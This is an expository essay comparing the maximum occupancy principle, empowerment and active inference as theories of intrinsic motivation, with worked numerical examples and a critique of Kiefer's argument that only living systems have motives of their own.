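Differentiating with respect to t and multiplying by t shows that t × C′(t) has the same value at t/n as at t. Repeating this with other whole numbers, and then using smoothness, shows that the value is the same at every probability between 0 and 1. So t × C′(t) is a constant, −k, and integrating gives C(t) = −k ln t. The second condition makes k positive. The average of −k ln p over the possible steps is Shannon's entropy, up to the choice of unit.

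The theorem is sound, but its conditions exclude some natural ideas of occupancy. For example, we could measure how much of a city a tourist has occupied by counting the different streets she has walked down. This measure fails the first condition because a second visit to a street adds nothing, however improbable that visit was. By contrast, an agent that follows the principle can keep gaining occupancy in a single spot forever, as long as it has many things to do there.

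The theorem also treats each action and its resulting state as one combined step, which gives the two entropies equal weight. Letting the weights α and β differ is a further modelling choice, and most of the experiments set β to 0. No theorem of this kind could show that animals or machines seek occupancy.

### The optimal policy and a worked example

In a world without chance, with α = 1 and β = 0, the agent maximises the entropy of its present choice plus γ times the average value of the state it will reach. This is the objective for reward plus an entropy bonus at a temperature of 1, with discounted future value in place of reward, so the solution has the same exponential form. In general, the best policy is

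π*(a|s) = exp{[β H(S′|s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′)]/α} / Z(s)

where this Σ runs over the possible next states s′, and Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The value of the state satisfies

V(s) = α ln Z(s)

This is the theory's Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues proved that it has exactly one solution. A computer can find that solution by starting from any guess at the values and applying the equation repeatedly.

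Suppose an agent with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9 must choose among three doors. The first leads to a room where it will always have four actions, the second to a room where it will always have two, and the third to death, which the theory models as an absorbing state with a single action. In a room with n actions, the best policy is to choose each action with equal probability, so V = ln n + 0.9V, which gives V = 10 ln n. The four-action room is worth 13.86 nats, the two-action room 6.93 and death 0.

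Each door's weight is exp(0.9V), which equals n⁹, so the three weights are 262,144, 512 and 1. The agent takes the first door 99.8% of the time, the second about once in 500 choices, and the third about once in 263,000.

How decisive the agent is depends heavily on how far ahead it looks:

| Discount factor | Weights (four actions : two actions : death) | Chance of choosing two actions | Chance of choosing death |
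| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 : 1 : 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 4 : 2 : 1 | 29% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 262,144 : 512 : 1 | 0.19% | 0.0004% |
| 0.99 | 4⁹⁹ : 2⁹⁹ : 1 | about 10⁻³⁰ | about 10⁻⁶⁰ |

An agent rewarded only with one point for each step it stayed alive would never choose death, but it would have no preference between the two rooms. The occupancy agent has a strong preference between them, and it avoids death with very high probability but not with certainty.

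The same arithmetic shows how a drive towards variety can produce single-minded behaviour. Suppose the agent can reach the four-action room only through a corridor where it can only walk forward. With γ = 0.9, a three-step corridor reduces the value of that route to 10.11 nats, and the agent still prefers it to the two-action room by about 17 to 1. With six steps the preference drops to about 3 to 2, and with seven it reverses. An agent that takes the corridor gives up choice now to have more later, much as someone might complete a dull degree for the careers it opens up.

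### Absolute and relative entropy

In the training of language models, developers usually measure entropy relative to a default policy, through the KL penalty. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that this would defeat their principle. If the default spreads its choices evenly over the actions available in a state, the relative version of the return at each step is

H(A|s) − ln(number of available actions)

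An agent that chooses evenly among four actions earns ln 4 − ln 4, or zero. It also earns zero with two actions or when dead. The three doors then have equal weights, so the agent walks through the third one a third of the time. Without a reward to steer it, such an agent moves at random whether or not it is about to die.

So the principle needs absolute entropy, which brings back the problem of splitting one option into two. If someone lists each action in the two-action room twice, once for each hand, the room's weight rises from 512 to 262,144, although the agent can still reach only the same places. For a robot with a fixed set of motor commands, the hardware may determine the list. The right list for an animal is much less clear, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues leave open how an agent learns which actions it has.

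### The experiments

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared occupancy agents with reward seekers in several simulated worlds. The reward seeker earned 1 point for each step it stayed alive and 0 when it died. To vary its behaviour, the researchers made it take a random action with a fixed probability, usually tuned so that it lived about as long as the occupancy agent.

The first world had four connected rooms of 5 × 5 cells, with food in the far corner of each. An agent could hold up to 100 units of energy, spent one per step, and died at zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, the occupancy agent roamed all four rooms and eventually visited every cell, unless the food was very meagre. When its energy ran low, it headed for food with little or no variation in its movements. The reward seeker, which acted at random 45% of the time, spent most of its life near one food source and usually did not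 visit the whole arena. An agent that always moved at random died before exploring much.

In a variant, actions in one room sent the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Agents with a larger β spent more time in that room because they valued surprising transitions. But agents that were far-sighted enough stayed away because they could not reliably get food there.

The second world contained a mouse, a cat that tended to chase it, a home the cat could not enter, and food at the far end of the arena. The occupancy-seeking mouse often lured the cat around an obstacle and ran for the unguarded food. It went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while up to 90% of the reward-seeking mouse's circuits were clockwise. The occupancy-seeking mouse fled from the cat when well fed but risked capture to eat when starving.

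In the third task, the agent controlled a cart with a pole and died if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the edge of its track. The reward seeker kept the pole nearly upright. The occupancy agent continually swung it from side to side, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call dancing. In the 2013 simulation, the pole instead settled near the position from which the most futures were open. The occupancy agent keeps moving because it gets no reward from options it never uses.

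Finally, they trained a simulated four-legged robot. The state space was too large for an exact solution, so they used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that normally maximises reward plus entropy, and set the reward to zero. The robot died if its torso touched the ground or rose too high. It learned to walk, jump and spin, and it travelled much farther than the reward seeker, which spent long periods hardly moving. In a version with food and a limited store of energy, it went straight to the food and then made random excursions away from it.

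These results show that one simple rule can make an agent's behaviour varied when it is safe and focused when it is in danger. They are weaker evidence against the reward view. The reward seeker acted randomly at a fixed rate, even when close to starving, whereas the occupancy agent could adjust its randomness to the risk. In the four rooms, the reward seeker also received a tiny bonus for reaching food, which may partly explain why it stayed there. A stronger rival would combine a reward for staying alive with an entropy bonus. That agent could also adjust its randomness to the risk, and the algorithm that trained the robot is designed for this combination.

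*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) dropped the earlier assumption that the agent knows its whole situation. It placed an agent on a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Each source could fill or empty at random, and the agent could check a source only by going there, so it had to act on its estimate of how likely each was to hold food. When the agent had more than about 15 of a possible 30 units of energy, it explored widely and often switched between sources, and when it had less, it concentrated on finding food.

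### One objective above every drive

*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest statement of the theory. It arranges motivation in three levels. The top level is a single permanent objective, such as occupying the space of possible paths. The second is temporary drives, such as thirst, and the third is goals, such as walking to one of two wells. Drinking satisfies the goal and ends the thirst, but the objective remains and will give rise to new drives. In this account, pain and fatigue warn the agent that it is near a state with no further options.

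Moreno-Bote and colleagues argue that making entropy maximisation the single objective avoids an infinite regress, in which every goal needs a higher goal to explain it. A single reward would also end the regress, and they themselves mention survival as another possible objective. The argument supports having some ultimate objective, but it doesn't show that the objective is entropy.

The evidence for entropy in particular has to come from behaviour. Moreno-Bote and colleagues cite rats that explored mazes when they could have stayed in a cage with free food, and zebrafish that kept moving although every location was equally rewarding. In mice exploring an open arena without rewards, bursts of the brain chemical dopamine made the accompanying movement more likely to recur and the movements that followed more varied. These findings count against the idea that animals act only for food and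 water. They fit the occupancy principle, but they also fit a drive to gain information or an evolved reward for exploring.

Birdsong illustrates the difficulty of telling occupancy and reward theories apart. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that adult male songbirds still vary their songs after mastering them, which counts against theories in which variation disappears once learning is complete. Yet the birds vary their songs more when alone than when courting a female. An occupancy theorist could say that they vary their songs wherever variety does little harm, while a reward theorist could say that they practise when alone and perform for females.

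Moreno-Bote and colleagues also ask whether an infinitely bad reward for dying would have the same effect as an absorbing state. They say it would not, because the reward maximiser would keep as far from danger as possible, in a fixed way, while the occupancy agent would use all the safe paths. They describe the occupancy agent as excluding moves to terminal states. But the optimal policy gives every available action some probability, so if a fatal action is available, the agent only approximately excludes it, as in the example of the three doors.

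They acknowledge where the principle leads in extreme cases, giving the example of a gambler who finds a roulette game with a vast number of possible bets and plays it for ever, because no other activity offers as many paths. If the roulette always offered a million bets and the rest of life a thousand actions at every moment, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would favour the roulette by 10²⁷ to 1, even if every bet paid nothing.

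## The view that agents seek variety they can control or predict

In two older theories of motivation, agents value variety only under certain conditions. According to the theory of empowerment, agents seek variety that their own actions control. A gambler who can place a million different bets has plenty of variety, but the choice hardly matters if no bet ever pays. According to active inference, agents act to bring about the observations that their model of the world leads them to expect, and to reduce their uncertainty. In the first of the two papers from 2025, Kiefer argued that both theories, along with the maximum occupancy principle, are forms of constrained entropy maximisation.

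### Empowerment

Sugar lets a bacterium reach more places, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for a single quantity behind such examples. They treated the agent's body and surroundings as a communication channel that carries information from its actions to its sensors. They did not simply count the agent's available actions, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several.

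The information that gets through is the mutual information between the action A and the later observation O:

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O|A) = H(A) − H(A|O)

In the first form, H(O) measures how varied the outcomes are, and H(O|A) measures how much of that variety remains once the action is known. The second form gives the same value by subtracting the uncertainty about the action that remains after seeing the outcome from the variety of the actions. The value depends on how often the agent takes each action. Empowerment is the highest value that any set of action probabilities can give, which is the capacity of the channel. A can also stand for a sequence of actions, with O as the sensor reading at the end.

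Suppose a panel has four buttons, each of which lights a different lamp. If the agent presses them equally often, H(O) is 2 bits and H(O|A) is 0, so empowerment is 2 bits. If every button instead lights one of the four lamps at random, H(O) is still 2 bits, but H(O|A) is also 2 bits, so empowerment is 0. If each button lights its own lamp 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, empowerment is 0.64 bits.

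This measure avoids one problem with the occupancy principle, which counts duplicate actions as extra variety. Adding four buttons that do the same as the first four leaves empowerment at 2 bits. However, the number of options now depends on the agent's sensors. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The same page appears either way, but the actions differ for an agent that can feel which hand moved. A finer sensor can therefore raise empowerment even if the agent has no more influence on the world.

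When every action has a single certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. The survey *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) illustrates this with an agent on a grid that can step in four directions or stand still. On open ground, the agent can reach any of 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is 5.9 bits. From a corner it can reach only 21 cells, which lowers its empowerment to 4.4 bits, so an agent that seeks empowerment moves away from corners.

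Once the agent is in the open, it may stop there and keep its options without ever using them. Salge and colleagues stress that the action probabilities in the definition serve only to score a state by what the agent *could* do there, and are not the agent's policy. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes the same point about measuring the influence of a human who acts alongside a robot.

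Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with death, so this theory also gives an agent a reason to stay alive. They acknowledge that the agent will not seek a state that someone else wants it to reach if that state offers little control.

### Active inference

Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed, begins with a generative model. This is a probability distribution P(o, s) over observations o and the hidden states s of the world that cause them. To perceive, the agent forms a belief Q(s) about the hidden state and adjusts it to minimise its variational free energy:

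F = average of −log P(o, s) − H(Q)

The average is over Q. The first term is low when the belief favours states that are likely under the model and explain the observation, and the second term favours spread-out beliefs. F is lowest when the belief is the one given by Bayes' theorem, and it then equals −log P(o), the agent's surprise at what it observed.

To act, the agent compares policies, which in this literature are planned sequences of actions. It predicts the states and observations that would follow from each policy π and computes the expected free energy:

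G(π) = KL(Q(o|π) ‖ P(o)) + average of H(P(o|s))

Here P(o) is the distribution of observations that the agent prefers. The first term, called risk, measures how far the predicted observations depart from the preferred ones. The second, called ambiguity, measures how unpredictable the observations would be even if the agent knew the state.

A hypothetical bird prefers to see berries 80% of the time and can fly to one of four places. It sees perfectly in the clearing, on the hillside and in the orchard. The thicket is so dark that the bird seems to see berries half the time whether or not there are any.

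| Place | Chance of berries | Risk (nats) | Ambiguity (nats) | Expected free energy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hillside | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Orchard | 100% | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Clearing | 50% | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Thicket | 50% | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.92 |

The clearing beats the thicket because the bird would learn something there. It even ties with the orchard, where berries are certain. A second formula for the same quantity makes the reason clearer:

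G(π) = −(average of log P(o)) − information gain

The information gain is how much the bird expects its observation to reduce its uncertainty about the state. It is 0.69 nats in the clearing and zero in the orchard, and this difference exactly offsets the clearing's poorer prospects.

### Preferences and rewards

In the second formula, log P(o) serves as a reward. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* shows what happens when parts of the theory are removed. Without the information gain, the agent maximises expected utility, as in reinforcement learning. With the information gain but no preferences, it only seeks information. Without both the ambiguity and the preferences, it maximises the entropy of what happens around it. In the preprint of the 2025 paper, Kiefer accepts that in computer models the preference distribution "functions similarly to an *ad hoc* reward function".

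Some argue that P(o) is part of the agent's model of the world rather than a reward. An animal has to keep its temperature and blood sugar within certain limits to survive, and P(o) describes the observations typical of an animal that does so. On this reading, a mammal keeps warm because it *expects* to be warm. Kiefer adds that such preferences are built into the agent and do not have to be learned.

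There is also a mathematical difference. The bird ranks the hillside above the orchard, although it sometimes finds no berries on the hillside. No fixed reward for seeing berries or seeing none could produce this ranking, because the value of an 80% chance of berries would always lie between the value of certainly seeing berries and that of certainly seeing none. Matching a distribution therefore falls outside Sutton's reward hypothesis, for much the same reason as a liking for coin tosses does.

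The claim that preferences are expectations is less secure. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) points out that P(o) has two meanings in this literature: what the agent prefers to observe and what its model predicts it will observe. The predictions change as the agent learns, but the preferences usually don't. Champion and colleagues tried to derive four common formulas for expected free energy from one definition. They found a definition that yields all four, but nobody had justified it, and it restricts what an agent can prefer. For example, if a faulty thermometer reads "warm" at most 70% of the time whatever the temperature, the definition doesn't allow an agent to prefer reading "warm" 80% of the time. Another definition has a known justification but yields only two of the formulas, and not the one with information gain.

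*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) questions where the drive to explore comes from. The usual argument is that an agent that minimises free energy now must expect to go on doing so, and that this makes it curious. The paper shows that the natural extension of free energy into the future equals expected free energy plus the information gain, which cancels the credit for exploring. By that measure the orchard scores 0.22, the hillside 0.50, and the clearing and the thicket 0.92 each. The bird would fly to the orchard and see no advantage in a clear view. Curiosity may still be worth building into an agent, but active inference assumes it rather than deriving it from the minimisation of free energy.

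### Kiefer's unification

Kiefer begins with the two ways of writing mutual information as an entropy minus a conditional entropy. In the first, an empowered agent maximises the entropy of its observations under the constraint that its actions determine them. In the second, it maximises the entropy of its actions under the constraint that its observations reveal them. Kiefer calls the conditional entropy an energy, by analogy with physics, but the equations are identities and the analogy only gives the term a name.

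Next, Kiefer removes the preferences from active inference. Expected free energy then equals the negative information gain, so an agent that minimises it maximises the mutual information between hidden states and observations. This holds exactly if the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem, and approximately otherwise. Kiefer argues that because the agent's actions influence the states, it also effectively maximises the mutual information between actions and observations, which would make it an empowerment seeker.

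The button panels show that this does not follow. On the working panel, an agent that knows the wiring knows which lamp each button will light, so its information gain is 0 while its empowerment is 2 bits. On the random panel, it has to look to learn which lamp has come on, so its information gain is 2 bits while its empowerment is 0. An agent seeking information gain would therefore prefer the random panel, while one seeking empowerment would prefer the working panel. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) draws a similar contrast between empowerment, which concerns control, and expected free energy, which emphasises information.

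Minimising free energy and gaining control can still go together in practice. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on measuring agency in AI systems, distinguishes the control an agent has from the control it believes it has. It reports that believed control grows as an agent explores to minimise free energy, because the agent learns what its actions do. This result applies to worlds where such learning leads to control, and it does not show that the two objectives are equivalent.

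Kiefer then writes empowerment itself as a free energy, starting from

I(π; o) = H(π) − H(o|π)

where π is the policy and o the final observation. This equation combines half of one correct form with half of the other, and it holds only when H(π) and H(o) are equal. The difference shows up as soon as the numbers of buttons and lamps differ, even if the agent presses all the buttons equally often:

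| Panel | Mutual information (bits) | Kiefer's expression (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four buttons, each with its own lamp | 2 | 2 |
| Four buttons, four lamps at random | 0 | 0 |
| Eight buttons, two for each of four lamps | 2 | 3 |
| Four buttons, two lamps at random | 0 | 1 |

Kiefer's expression gives credit for duplicate buttons. For a single choice, it matches the occupancy principle with a negative weight on unpredictable outcomes, which Kiefer elsewhere describes as an approximation to empowerment. Replacing H(o|π) with H(π|o) fixes the problem. The formula keeps the entropy of the policies, which Kiefer needs, but it must now be possible to tell from the outcome which policy the agent followed.

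Kiefer then splits H(o|π) into ambiguity, H(o|s), and uncertainty about the state, H(s|π). An exact split would also subtract H(s|o,π), the uncertainty about the state that remains after the observation. Omitting this term makes no difference in the clearing, where the bird sees everything, but doubles the result in the thicket from 0.69 to 1.39 nats. Kiefer concludes from the split that empowerment contains both a drive to reduce ambiguity and a drive to control states.

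A corrected derivation supports something close to this view. Empowerment is the agent's control over states minus the part of that control it cannot detect in its observations. But undetected control is different from ambiguity. If the working panel also displayed a random digit after each press, ambiguity would rise by 3.3 bits and empowerment would stay at 2 bits.

Kiefer also draws on the appendix to *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), in which Friston and colleagues call empowerment a special case of active inference when all policies are equally risky. In ordinary active inference, the ambiguity term has a weight of 1. To write free energy as risk minus empowerment, they instead define the weight as whatever makes the term equal the remaining uncertainty about the policy, so the match with empowerment holds by definition.

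Risk and empowerment can also cancel each other out. Suppose the agent prefers all four lamps equally. On the working panel, every policy leads to a single lamp, so each has a risk of 2 bits, and empowerment is also 2 bits. On the random panel, both are 0. Free energy is therefore 0 on both panels, and minimising it gives the agent no reason to choose the panel the agent can control, even though all the policies on each panel are equally risky. Minimising free energy favours control only if risk stays fixed while control varies.

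Kiefer is on firmer ground about the entropy of policies. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues had objected that active inference picks a single best policy, so that its agents should behave less variously than occupancy agents. In reply, Kiefer points to a quantity called generalised free energy:

F = average of G(π) − H(Q(π))

Here Q(π) is the probability the agent gives policy π. F is lowest when each probability is proportional to exp(−G(π)), by the same argument as for reward with an entropy bonus. The bird would then choose the hillside 33% of the time, the orchard and the clearing 27% each, and the thicket 13%. Many models also include a temperature, which can make the choice almost deterministic.

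That result is exact given the objective, but the reason for accepting the objective is a matter of interpretation. Kiefer treats the policy as another hidden variable, so inference should keep its entropy as high as the constraints allow. This makes sense for an ordinary hidden variable, because a belief should not be more definite than the evidence warrants. But a bird that has yet to choose where to fly is not missing evidence about its choice, so it needs some other reason to stay undecided.

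Kiefer concludes that the theories differ mainly in their explicit constraints. Empowerment requires outcomes to depend on actions, and active inference requires observations to fit the agent's model. The occupancy principle has no such explicit constraint, though Kiefer argues that it tacitly relies on one when it separates the agent from its environment. This is a fair description of a family resemblance, and Kiefer does not claim that the agents would behave alike. The published paper stresses that an agent committed to a specific goal no longer keeps its options open.

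But the theories differ in more than their constraints. An empowered agent seeks a wide range of *possible* outcomes, an occupancy agent seeks variety in what it actually does, and the entropy in variational free energy is the entropy of the agent's beliefs. The family of theories is also larger than Kiefer's three, since an ordinary reward-seeking agent with an entropy bonus fits the same description.

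### Whether the principle explains anything

Active inference is based on the more general free energy principle, according to which anything that stays distinct from its surroundings over time will behave as if it were inferring what lies outside it. The thing and its surroundings influence each other only through the boundary between them, called a Markov blanket.

Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2022), in *On Bayesian Mechanics*, argue that the free energy principle and constrained maximum entropy are two views of the same thing. Variational free energy is an average of −log P minus an entropy, so minimising it amounts to maximising the entropy with the average as a constraint. The argument also involves a change of viewpoint, from a thing that minimises free energy given its model of the world to an observer who describes that thing by the most spread-out distribution that still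 has its typical features.

This supports Kiefer's reading of the mathematics but reveals little about motivation. A weather forecaster can be exactly as unsure about tomorrow as the evidence warrants without wanting the weather to vary. Ramstead and colleagues also conclude that living things organise themselves *because* entropy increases, not in spite of it. That claim is about thermodynamic entropy and needs physical premises that the algebra does not contain.

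Critics object that a principle cannot explain any system if it fits every system. This objection is especially strong against constrained entropy. Suppose an agent takes three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Assign each action the number −log p, which gives 0.69, 1.20 and 1.61 nats. The average is 1.03 nats, and no other probabilities with that average have a higher entropy. The same method works for any probabilities, so every pattern of behaviour maximises entropy under some constraint. Silver and colleagues conceded that reward theorists face the same problem.

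Ramstead and colleagues accept that the free energy principle is true of stones as well as brains. They acknowledge that it began as a theory of the brain, but argue that the principle is a mathematical structure with no specific empirical content. They compare it to the principle of stationary action in physics, which physicists use to derive equations of motion for particular systems, and experiments test those particular models. They also see the generality as a merit, because a principle that held only for minds or living things would suggest that these obey special laws of their own. One objection is that some simple systems, such as a few coupled springs, lack a Markov blanket. Ramstead and colleagues reply that, in a broad class of systems, blankets become almost certain as the number of parts grows.

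The reply successfully defends the principle, but most of a theory of motivation is still missing. The claim that an animal maximises entropy under constraints predicts nothing until someone specifies the constraints, and they must do so before watching the animal. For example, the bird's 80% would have to come from its physiology rather than from counting how often it visits the hillside.

Ramstead and colleagues also state that their framework cannot support conclusions about what separates living from non-living systems. Kiefer's second paper makes that distinction, so its argument needs premises beyond the free energy principle about the physical make-up of organisms and machines.

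## The view that only living systems have motives of their own

Kiefer's argument that simulated agents have no motives of their own depends on how organisms and computers physically work. Several biologists and philosophers have reached similar conclusions about AI. Most appeal to metabolism rather than entropy, and some reject the free energy principle, which Kiefer accepts.

### The argument step by step

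Kiefer's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In any physical system, the structures that hold knowledge are energetic constraints. They make some states more probable than others.
2. Constraints guide activity but do not start it.
3. A desire, or any other motive, has to start action from within the system that has it.
4. In a living system, physical variability at small scales helps to produce what the whole organism does.
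5. A digital computer can run a program only by preventing such variability from affecting the program.
6. A simulated agent exists only as part of a program.
7. Therefore a simulated agent can have knowledge but no motives of its own.

Kiefer holds that knowledge is an energetic constraint in any physical system, living or not, whether it is a brain, a memory chip or a footprint in wet sand. The footprint holds information about a foot and steers any water that runs into it, but it does not start anything. Similarly, knowing the way to the shop does not make anyone go there. On this view, only living agents "harness entropy in the endogenous generation of actions".

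Kiefer also leaves open the possibility that people could build a machine with motives. Kiefer thinks thermodynamic computing, which uses the hardware's physical noise as part of the calculation, is already enough for this at a small scale. Kiefer mentions Xenobots, artificial organisms assembled from living cells, but advises great caution about creating complex synthetic life.

### Life as fire

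Kiefer uses the word *life* much more broadly than biologists do. In its most general sense, it means movement that needs no outside force to sustain it, which Kiefer equates with oscillation or kinetic energy. Particular forms of life, such as cells and animals, arise where constraints channel flows of energy. An agent is whatever originates a change. For example, a chemical that dissolves the plaque in a pipe is a corrosive agent, but the person who pours it in is not.

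Fire is Kiefer's purest illustration of life. Someone building a campfire provides a spark, kindling, small sticks and then logs, stacked so that air enters at the bottom and smoke leaves at the top. The person supplies only these constraints. Once lit, the fire spreads by itself, and it can consume larger objects as it gets hotter. Kiefer describes organisms as "higher-order fires", which are more interesting than a merely bigger fire because their fuel consists of smaller fires. The metabolism inside a cell is one of these smaller fires. It drives the cell to divide, and the spread of the cells is a second fire made out of the first.

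Kiefer admits that this definition of agency seems at first to exclude nothing, since electricity flows through a computer too and its parts fluctuate like those of anything else. Kiefer distinguishes computers by what their fluctuations contribute, and compares a computer to a sign made of flaming letters. The message depends only on the shape that someone gave the fire, so the sign would read the same with light bulbs instead of flames.

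Suppose a circuit reads any voltage above 0.5 volts as a 1 and anything below it as a 0. If a wire at 1 volt fluctuates by a few hundredths of a volt, nothing in the program changes. If it drops by more than half a volt, the circuit reads a 0 and the program goes wrong. The variability therefore either has no effect on the program or causes an error. Kiefer suggests that a computer running an AI model may contain no coherent agent at the scale where people see intelligence, however active its electrons are.

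Kiefer accepts that some readers will see this as a version of *élan vital*, the philosopher Henri Bergson's idea of a vital impulse. Kiefer replies that Bergson's idea, read charitably, is about the universe's tendency to produce novelty as entropy increases, not about a special substance.

More seriously, the argument assumes that movement and entropy occur together. Kiefer takes entropy to measure the uncertainty that accompanies life's movement, but either can occur without the other. The Earth goes round the Sun with nothing pushing it, and astronomers can predict its position centuries ahead. A well-shuffled pack of cards in a drawer has about 226 bits of entropy and does not move. So even if a motive must be able to start movement, it does not follow that the motive comes from entropy.

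### Mortal computation

Kiefer uses the idea of "mortal computation" to distinguish organisms from simulated agents. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) recounts that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton introduced the term in 2022. Analogue chips differ slightly because no manufacturing process is perfect. A neural network trained on one chip may come to depend on that chip's quirks, so its settings are useless on another. When the chip fails, the network's knowledge is lost. *Mortal Computation* (2023) suggests that artificial general intelligence may require computation of this kind.

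Ordinary software is "immortal" because another machine can run it. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* defines this more precisely using the instruction set, a list of basic operations that every processor in a family can perform. A program combines these operations, so it runs on any processor that supports them, whatever the details of its circuits. A computation is mortal if no instruction set defines it.

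Kiefer requires a stronger form of mortality than Hinton's, one in which the physical fluctuations of the hardware directly carry out the system's thinking. A network that is mortal in Hinton's sense might depend on one transistor that always conducts slightly better than its neighbours, while random noise contributes nothing to what the network does. That network would be lost with its chip, but it would not meet Kiefer's condition. The argument depends on the system's use of fluctuations, and the impossibility of making copies is a side effect.

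The side effect matters in practice, though, because developers can put the same digital model on thousands of machines and easily share what one copy learns with all the others, whereas mortal systems cannot share knowledge this way. Kiefer therefore sees a tension between scaling up a system's knowledge and giving it sophisticated agency, and thinks people who worry about alignment should welcome this tension.

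### Physical and inferential free energy

To connect physical variability with the mind, Kiefer proposes that the free energy of physics and the free energy of inference are the same quantity in different units. In physics, the Helmholtz free energy of a body at temperature T is its average energy minus T times its thermodynamic entropy. If Q(x) is the probability that the body is in arrangement x, E(x) is the energy of that arrangement, and k is Boltzmann's constant, then

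F(physical) = average of E(x) − kT × H(Q)

The variational free energy of active inference has the same form, with x now a possible hidden state of the world and Q(x) the agent's belief in it:

F(inferential) = average of −log P(o, x) − H(Q)

Suppose that each arrangement of the body stands for one hidden state, that the probability of the arrangement equals the degree of belief, and that

E(x) = −kT log P(o, x)

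Substituting this into the physical formula gives kT times the inferential formula. The two quantities then rise and fall together, and a body that reaches thermal equilibrium also reaches the belief given by Bayes' theorem.

A molecular switch whose two positions stand for "berries" and "no berries" shows how this could work. If the "berries" position is lower in energy by kT log 4, about 5.7 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, the switch will spend 80% of its time there. The jiggling of the switch is itself the 80% belief, so no separate number records it. A digital computer would instead store the number 0.8 in circuits whose jiggling doesn't affect it.

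Other researchers distinguish between the two free energies. Gottwald and Braun stress that they are different quantities with a formal relationship. *Making the Thermodynamic Cost of Active Inference Explicit* (Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith, 2024) describes organisms as trading one off against the other, which requires that the two can differ. *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* points out that thermodynamic entropy concerns a system's own microscopic state, not what that state represents. The physics of the switch, for example, does not determine whether it represents berries or rain.

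Kiefer calls the identity a working hypothesis. An engineer could make it true of a device by choosing the right energies, but whether it is true of brains is an empirical question. It is also not obvious that an animal would benefit from it. If the switch warmed up by 30 degrees, the 80% belief would fall to 78%, even though the berries had not changed.

The hypothesis also concerns belief more directly than motivation. A switch can represent 80% confidence that berries are present without having any motive to get them. Kiefer adds that only this kind of direct physical representation lets the universal tendency towards entropy drive an agent's decisions, but this assumes the conclusion the argument was meant to support.

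### Organisms that build themselves

Many who agree with Kiefer about today's AI start from the fact that an organism continually makes its own parts. In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) distinguish processes from constraints. Processes are the changes going on in an open system far from equilibrium, and constraints act on those processes while staying the same over the relevant period. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction without being used up. Over a longer period the enzyme decays, and the cell has to replace it with the help of other constraints. Closure means that the constraints depend on and maintain one another. Although its organisation is closed in this sense, the system is thermodynamically open because it takes in matter and energy.

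Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, use closure to explain how organisms can have purposes. The effects of a heart's beating help explain why the heart continues to exist, because the body could not maintain it without circulation. They consider closure highly unlikely outside biology and describe simpler self-organising systems as a controversial case.

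*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) applies this reasoning to AI. A cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats, and the conditions inside the cell allow them to fold and assemble. The resulting membrane preserves those conditions by controlling what enters and leaves. The cell's most basic goal, to keep existing, comes from this circular process, whereas an algorithm's goals come from the people who provide its instructions and data.

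Jaeger classes candle flames as non-living because they do not use energy to build constraints that keep the whole process going. In Kiefer's example, a person supplies the constraints by stacking the logs. The two disagree about more than the word *life*, since Kiefer thinks constraints shape a push that comes from entropy, while Jaeger thinks living things differ from flames in how their constraints produce further constraints. Both accounts require a flow of energy, but if Jaeger is right, goals do not originate in physical variability.

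*Every body's gotta eat* (Nave, 2022) illustrates the importance of metabolism with the control centre of Britain's electricity grid. The centre holds the voltage steady, forecasts demand, and can order a power station in Snowdonia to release water when millions of households make their morning coffee. It also depends on its own success, since it needs electricity and its backup generators would eventually run out. But after a blackout its wires and transistors would still be there, and it would start again when the power returned, whereas a bacterium without energy falls apart. Nave concludes that only a system like the bacterium, whose parts depend on its activity, has its own existence as a goal.

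Nave also argues that the free energy principle cannot capture this difference, because it describes a kind of stability that pendulums and people share. Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025), in *What Drives the Brain?*, consider the principle incompatible with their theory of organisms, partly because the principle specifies a system's possible states in advance, whereas living things acquire possibilities that nobody could have listed beforehand.

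Even so, Chollat-Namy and Montévil come close to Kiefer in two respects. They hold that cells move and multiply by default, without needing a stimulus, and that some disorganisation lets an organism reorganise itself. They discuss psychedelic drugs, which increase the entropy of brain activity and seem to make people's beliefs and perspectives easier to change. This suggests that variability can help to alter an existing motive, which is a smaller role than supplying one.

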